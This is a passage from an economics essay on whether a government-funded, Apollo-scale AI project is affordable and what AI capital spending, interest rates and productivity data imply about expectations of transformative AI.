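The energy crisis of the 1970s is a less encouraging precedent. President Carter called the effort to solve it the moral equivalent of war, yet federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service attributes the contrast with the atomic bomb and the moon landing to three differences. Energy research responded to an economic threat rather than a military rival, served several conflicting goals rather than one, and had to produce things that private customers would buy rather than technology for the government's own use.

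AI has some features that favor large government spending and others that weigh against it. China is a military rival, but there is no agreed test for when a developer has built transformative AI, and most customers for the technology would be private. The work also already has private funding, which a moon landing did not.

Aschenbrenner's strongest example is Covid. In February 2020 few officials took the disease seriously, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. But by then people were dying and businesses had closed, so the threat was no longer a forecast. Much of the money also went directly to households and firms, whereas spending on a training cluster would go to chipmakers and builders. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds Aschenbrenner's premises about scale and military importance plausible but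 denies that they must lead to a government takeover.

### What an Apollo-sized project could train

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Berg and Ho asked how large a model such a program could train if it spent $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as NASA's budget at its peak, for three years.

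They first worked out how much computing the money would buy:

*operations = money for hardware × operations per second per dollar × running time × share of capacity used*

They assumed that hardware takes 80 percent of the budget, that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, and that the chips train for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity. This gave about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. As a check, they calculated what one project could do if it pooled the chips that they projected Nvidia would sell to American companies anyway. It would have the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations.

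Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote. Training at that scale would come roughly two years ahead of the trend. Pooling the country's existing chips would alone bring training forward by about a year.

Supplying the electricity looked manageable. The cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that enough gas plants to power the cluster would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget.

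Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for such a project but also cut off its supply of chips. The estimate leaves out the rise in chip prices that a surge in demand would cause. Developers also test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and more money can't shorten those tests much. The government hasn't started such a project, so the 2027 date has slipped. However, chips have improved faster than the 30 percent a year that Berg and Ho assumed.

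This training run would still fit under the one percent ceiling. Hardware would take about $586 billion of the $732 billion budget. If chips last two years, as in the earlier calculation of a run's cost, 100 days of training would use up 14 percent of the hardware's value, or $80 billion. The government could match NASA's peak spending for three years, and the run itself would use only a quarter of what the ceiling allows.

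The largest run would not necessarily be transformative either. In the GATE model, automation begins to spread at about 10^30.5 operations of effective compute, 16 times the headline figure. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference, which would take two and a half years if their efficiency triples every year.

In the running example, whose figures are illustrative, reaching transformative AI two years sooner would be worth $10.8 trillion to the world, including about $2.7 trillion to US residents. The project would cost $732 billion, so it would need a 27 percent chance of success to break even for US residents, not counting security benefits or any income from the chips. The example assumes a 20 percent chance, which would put their expected benefit about $190 billion below the cost.

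When Berg and Ho wrote, $244 billion a year was close to what Nvidia's American customers were on course to spend on its hardware. The five big technology companies have since raised their planned spending to about three times that amount. An Apollo-sized budget would no longer far exceed private spending, so a government project would accelerate training mostly by concentrating chips in one place.

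### What Congress would have to approve

Congress normally handles spending in two steps. An authorization law creates a program and sets its terms. An appropriation law then gives an agency budget authority, the legal right to commit money. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion for the American chip industry but only authorized much larger sums for scientific research. Later appropriations for that research fell well short of the authorized amounts.

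Congress has to renew discretionary spending, which includes defense and NASA, every year. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, continues under standing law. An ordinary appropriation bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority, but the Senate limits it to mandatory spending, taxes and debt.

The next table compares 1 percent of GDP, about $315 billion, with parts of the federal budget. The discretionary figures are CBO's projections for fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

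| Item | Amount | 1 percent of GDP, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary spending | $1,880 billion | 17% of it |
| Nondefense discretionary spending | $996 billion | 32% of it |
| Defense | $885 billion | 36% of it |
| All federal research and development | about $200 billion | 1.6 times as much |
| Chip funding in the CHIPS Act, over five years | $52.7 billion | 6 times as much |
| NASA | about $25 billion | 13 times as much |

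The whole $1 trillion outlay would exceed a year's defense budget.

Cutting other programs to free up $315 billion would be painful, since that is almost a third of what Congress appropriates outside defense. Raising the money through income tax would mean collecting 11 percent more from individuals. Borrowing is easier in the short run, but at the 4.1 percent rate that CBO projected for ten-year Treasury notes in 2026, each year of the program would add about $13 billion to annual interest payments.

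The U.S. government is already borrowing heavily. In fiscal 2026 it spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion, and its total debt passed $40 trillion during the summer, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Net interest rose 8 percent to $1.05 trillion (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*). The deficit was 6.2 percent of GDP, compared with a 50-year average of 3.8 percent (Pringle, 2026, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*). Borrowing another one percent of GDP for an AI program would raise it to 7.2 percent.

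Lenders would probably accept the additional borrowing. The deficit in October 2026 was $409 billion, more than 1 percent of a year's GDP, though it included some payments that normally fall in November. Members of Congress who already consider the debt too high are more likely to object.

President Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, about $600 billion more than the $901 billion in outlays CBO had projected for the year. The difference is nearly 2 percent of GDP, which is above the one percent ceiling. The comparison is inexact because the request is for budget authority, some of which agencies would spend in later years.

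Congress has been slow to approve defense funding, even in a year when American forces were fighting. By mid-August it had enacted none of the requested money, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (Daniels, 2026). It then passed a stopgap law that froze spending levels until December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). In late October, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) listed the regular appropriations and a reconciliation bill as work for after the midterm elections.

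The Senate's main defense bill would provide $1.07 trillion, excluding military construction and nuclear weapons, which other bills fund. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that one-time funding can't achieve the military's goals without steady yearly increases. The committee moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money into the regular budget, according to its *Defense, 2027*. An AI computing cluster whose chips wear out in a few years would also need steady funding, which each new Congress could end.

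The administration plans to pay for more defense spending largely by cutting other programs. CBO estimates that the president's budget would add $2.4 trillion to discretionary defense outlays over ten years and cut $2.6 trillion from nondefense programs. AI spending at 1 percent of GDP would cost more than $3 trillion over the same period and would have to compete with both defense and nondefense programs for funding.

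### Paying without a large appropriation

A loan guarantee can support a great deal of investment with little money up front. The government promises to repay lenders if borrowers can't, and under the Federal Credit Reform Act the budget records only the expected cost of that promise. If the government guaranteed $1 trillion of data center loans, and expected 5 percent of borrowers to default and the sale of their assets to recover half of what they owed, Congress would have to provide about $25 billion.

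A guarantee saves much less when the project is likely to fail. If the same $1 trillion financed the single attempt in the running example, which has an 80 percent chance of failing, the expected loss would be about $400 billion, more than 1 percent of GDP. Guarantees therefore suit ordinary data centers with paying tenants. Even for those, the official figure may be too low, because defaults would probably happen together in a bust, when the government could least afford them. CBO also calculates the cost of federal credit at fair value, using the price private investors would charge for taking the risk.

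With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy computing or AI services once a supplier delivers them. The supplier bears the risk that construction goes wrong, and the government reduces the risk that customers don't appear. The $1 trillion cluster in the earlier example had to earn about $400 billion a year, so a promise to buy $100 billion of computing each year would cover about a quarter of that. But $100 billion is four times NASA's budget, and an agency generally can't sign a contract before Congress has given it the authority to pay. Weapons purchases show a more realistic scale. The Senate's defense bill includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts covering nine kinds of munitions.

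Equity gives taxpayers part of the profit. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. If it invested $250 billion in the $1 trillion attempt in return for a quarter of the owner's profit, and the owner kept 10 percent of the gain from success, the government's stake would be worth $310 billion on average. If the owner kept only 5 percent, the stake would be worth $155 billion, a loss that only the wider benefits to citizens could justify. The government would need the cash up front, and it has no unpaid grants on that scale to convert.

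Tax relief is politically easier because it needs no yearly vote once it is law. Its value depends on whether it is a faster deduction or a credit. A profitable company that deducts $1 trillion of equipment at once, instead of in five equal yearly parts, gains about $35 billion in present value at the 21 percent corporate tax rate and a 10 percent discount rate. The United States gives a 35 percent tax credit for building chip factories, and extending it to a $1 trillion cluster would cost the Treasury $350 billion, again more than 1 percent of GDP. The credit would count as lost revenue instead of spending, but it would add just as much to the deficit.

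The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president put orders for national defense ahead of a supplier's other customers, which can speed up a project without funding it. The government used the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, by Berg and Ho's count, and the Manhattan Project relied on a similar wartime priority rating. Berg and Ho suggest using the act to move an AI project to the front of the queue for power equipment, and even to requisition electricity from nearby plants. Other buyers would then wait longer or pay more, a cost that no budget would record. The act also has little force over TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

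These tools could help private companies build more than they otherwise would. But a gamble that would cost taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars would still be expensive, even if the tools made it look cheap on paper.

### China's public money

China's central government can direct banks, land and electricity toward a favored industry without a public fight over appropriations, but the sums it has announced are far below wartime levels. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest over several years, equal to roughly a quarter of 1 percent of one year's GDP. Bank of America estimated that the government would supply up to 400 billion yuan of China's AI capital spending in 2025, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

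Both figures are uncertain. Local governments give subsidies that no central budget records, and cheap state loans or power may matter more than grants. Even so, the Chinese government probably spends less on AI than the five American companies do. This weakens the argument that the US government must appropriate trillions to keep up, unless the Chinese government starts to mobilize or American investors pull back.

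### What voters want, and what could change it

American opinion in 2026 leans toward less AI rather than more. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count relayed by Political Wire, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. According to Capital B, the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents of data centers objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

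The ballot measures are a skewed sample, since such votes tend to happen where opposition is already organized. Someone who doesn't want a data center nearby might accept one on a remote military base. The poll was about speed, not public money, and a person who thinks companies are moving too fast could favor a government project to take control from them. Public money for safety research, which Jones proposed, would probably fit these opinions better than money for a larger cluster.

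An event that gives people visible evidence for the forecast is most likely to change them. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems on its own or helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading labs. A clear Chinese lead would be the closest parallel to 1961, because it would give Congress a rival and a goal. But with followers only months behind, either side's lead may be too short or too hard to see to have that effect.

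A disaster could also reduce support for larger AI development budgets. Pearl Harbor was an attack by another country, so building weapons was an obvious response. If an American company's model caused the harm, voters who already think AI is moving too fast might demand a halt. Congress might then spend heavily on defending power grids and hospitals without funding the next training run.

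## What present investment reveals about expected payoffs

By 2026, the large technology companies were already spending more than 1 percent of US GDP a year on AI, which they can do without a vote in Congress. If they are acting rationally, their budgets are evidence of what they expect to earn. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people believe from what they pay for, instead of asking them.

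Wachter and Wachter apply the method to the capital expenditure of five companies. They assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, then calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the companies to want so much capital.

### How they get a 2.7-fold boom

In the model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity doubles, the firm should double its capital, which brings the return on the last dollar back down to its user cost.

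The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment that had lost its value, and a quarter of the stock does so each year, they owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to invest $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity rose by a factor *m* just before 2024 and that the firms caught up in the first year, then replaced a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three:

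*2,452 = (m × 620 − 0.75 × 620) + 3 × 0.25 × m × 620*

*m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.69*

The companies would then want about $1.67 trillion of capital. At a user cost of 40 percent, that capital would have to earn about $670 billion a year after running costs, compared with $250 billion before the boom.

The return that investors require doesn't affect *m*, because a higher required return lowers desired capital by the same proportion before and after the boom. But *m* does depend on depreciation, and it falls to 2.2 if AI capital loses 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25.

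The result also depends on forecasts, which made up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. *m* is about 2.0 if the same calculation stops at the end of 2026, and only 1.4 if it stops at 2025. Those figures are probably too low, because no company can build everything it wants in a year or two, and spending plans have risen since the paper appeared.

### Growth by 2030

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a second boom of the same size in 2029 and a third in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

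| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | GDP added by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, without basing it on data. Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment figures. In that scenario, AI investment would settle at about $441 billion a year, well below the 2026 level, because the firms would only be replacing old equipment.

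Even the singularity scenario falls short of what some AI executives predict. Wachter and Wachter translate Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion. Reaching that output would take about three further booms. The 2026 budgets therefore make sense for a company that expects a large and profitable new industry but not transformative AI.

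They would also make sense for a company betting on a long shot. Because firms in the model commit their capital in advance, a chance *p* of a boom of size *m* changes the capital they want as follows:

*growth in desired capital = (1 − p + p × m^(2/3))^(3/2)*

A guaranteed 2.7-fold boom, a 50 percent chance of a 4.9-fold boom, and a 20 percent chance of a 13.5-fold boom all justify the same amount of capital, so we can't infer from total spending which of these the companies expect.

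Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of booms after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of about 1 percent. Investors who want a real return of 8 percent must therefore expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year, which in the model requires a 4 percent chance of another boom each year. This estimate is fragile because it attributes all of that growth to AI and assumes that 5 points of the 8 percent are a premium for holding shares. With a premium of 3 points, expected growth would be less than 5 percent.

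### Justified belief or bubble

The calculation measures what managers believe, and managers will order the same chips whether their beliefs are true or false. It would also have shown a boom in telecom carriers' spending in 2000, because many carriers believed that internet traffic was growing 16-fold a year.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may all be too optimistic, and that customers may not want much more AI at a price that covers its cost. Firms in a race may also overinvest because each plans for a market share that they can't all have. To see how much the race matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The productivity factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company's spending therefore implies high expectations even if it expects its rivals to fail. But if some companies do fail,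 less of the capital will survive and GDP will grow less.

Present investment could also understate expected payoffs, because cautious managers invest less than they should, as do firms with market power that limit capacity to keep prices high. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful one for decisions and the other two as tail cases. Wachter and Wachter write that if even the first boom fails to appear, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history."

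Rental prices give some evidence that doesn't depend on managers' beliefs. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips cost about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power supply. Cloud companies quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it cost about $0.2 million a year. After running costs, even the lowest quote brings in 142 percent of the rack's cost each year, compared with a user cost of 40 percent. Large customers pay less than the quoted prices and a rack may stand idle at times, but the margin is wide enough that the capacity already running looks justified. Rental prices could be much lower by the time the data centers ordered for 2028 open.

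### What interest rates should show

Bond prices reflect the expectations of a much wider group of investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that if these investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In either case borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory,

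*real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly extinction risk + γ × growth in consumption per person*

where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. At γ = 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year adds 8 percentage points to the rate. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The authors later developed the argument in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

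The argument is much stronger against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of transformative AI, as in the running example, and think it would make a bond due in 30 years worthless to them because they would be either dead or too rich to need the money. The bond loses a fifth of its value, but spread over 30 years, that raises its yield by only 0.7 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points, and a chance of about 91 percent would add 8. Low long-term rates are therefore consistent with the sort of odds at which a $1 trillion attempt might pay off.

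### What rates have done

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent in May 2023 as evidence against rapid progress. Wachter and Wachter put the rate at 2.7 percent three years later. Other evidence on the timing doesn't support attributing the rise to a growing belief in transformative AI, though its size would fit that explanation.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their four estimates rose by about a percentage point or more from lows in 2020 and 2021, and most of the rise came by the end of 2023. In the three-day windows around 26 AI model releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for only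 about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern over longer windows. Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around the dates of 30 releases, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus predicting an earlier date for general AI than they had before.

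In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when AI investment more than doubled over the same period. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly probability that investors assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, which is an odd response to faster AI progress. The simple model is probably missing something, which also weakens the original argument, because that argument relies on the same kind of model.

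One possibility is that the gains will go to a minority. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this kind, AI enriches people who own shares, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. This may offer some support, since it would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

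Treasury yields also include a small premium for the risk that the government defaults. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields needn't mean investors are pessimistic about AI, since faster growth would make the government's debt safer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would reduce US debt from about 120 to 65 percent of GDP over 30 years, and that the lower premium could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates.

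Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people who can't tell how rich they will be save more as a precaution. With a risk aversion of 3, the risk-free rate in Wachter and Wachter's model rises by 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and by little more than half a percentage point in the singularity scenario. The beliefs they infer from investment are therefore compatible with 2026 interest rates. Klein (2026) disagrees in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* because he thinks the 1990s suggest that real rates would be higher if a sustained productivity boom were coming.

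### Output so far

Budgets and bond prices reflect expectations, but AI's effect on the national accounts, which record what has already happened, is still limited. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), found few signs of a broad transformation in the data on total output and jobs.

This spending raises GDP by less than its full amount because the companies import much of the equipment. When a company buys a $100 server from Mexico, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the same $100 as an import. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment appeared to add more than one percentage point to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2025, but less than 0.3 after they subtracted imports. The net figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points. Importing the equipment doesn't change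 the investor's payoff, because a server earns the same amount wherever it was assembled.

Productivity figures are more relevant, since AI has to make work cheaper or better for the investment to pay off. Experiments with individual workers usually show productivity gains. But when Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI, they found no clear break in productivity trends. Bottlenecks elsewhere in a company can cancel out the gains from faster individual work.

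This is weak evidence about a payoff expected years later. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. If it saved 26 to 36 percent of the cost of that work, the total gain in productivity was 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal swings in productivity growth.

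Much of the equipment is also too new to have had an effect, and companies are still learning to use what they have. Soto and colleagues note that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. Statisticians may miss some of the gains, for example when AI makes a service cheaper and they measure its output by revenue.

Weak productivity data in 2026 should only slightly lower an investor's estimate of the chance that transformative AI will arrive in the early 2030s. As a rough calculation, suppose the investor starts at 20 percent and thinks weak data in 2026 is 80 percent likely if transformative AI will arrive by then and 90 percent likely if it won't. Seeing weak data should lower the estimate to 18 percent. The same data in 2030 would matter far more. If it were only 30 percent likely shortly before transformative AI arrived, and still 90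 percent likely otherwise, the estimate should fall from 20 percent to 8.

Weak productivity is a more immediate problem for the moderate scenario, in which AI adds an average of 0.8 percentage points a year to growth from 2024 to 2030. That is enough to show up in national statistics well before the end of the decade. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI.
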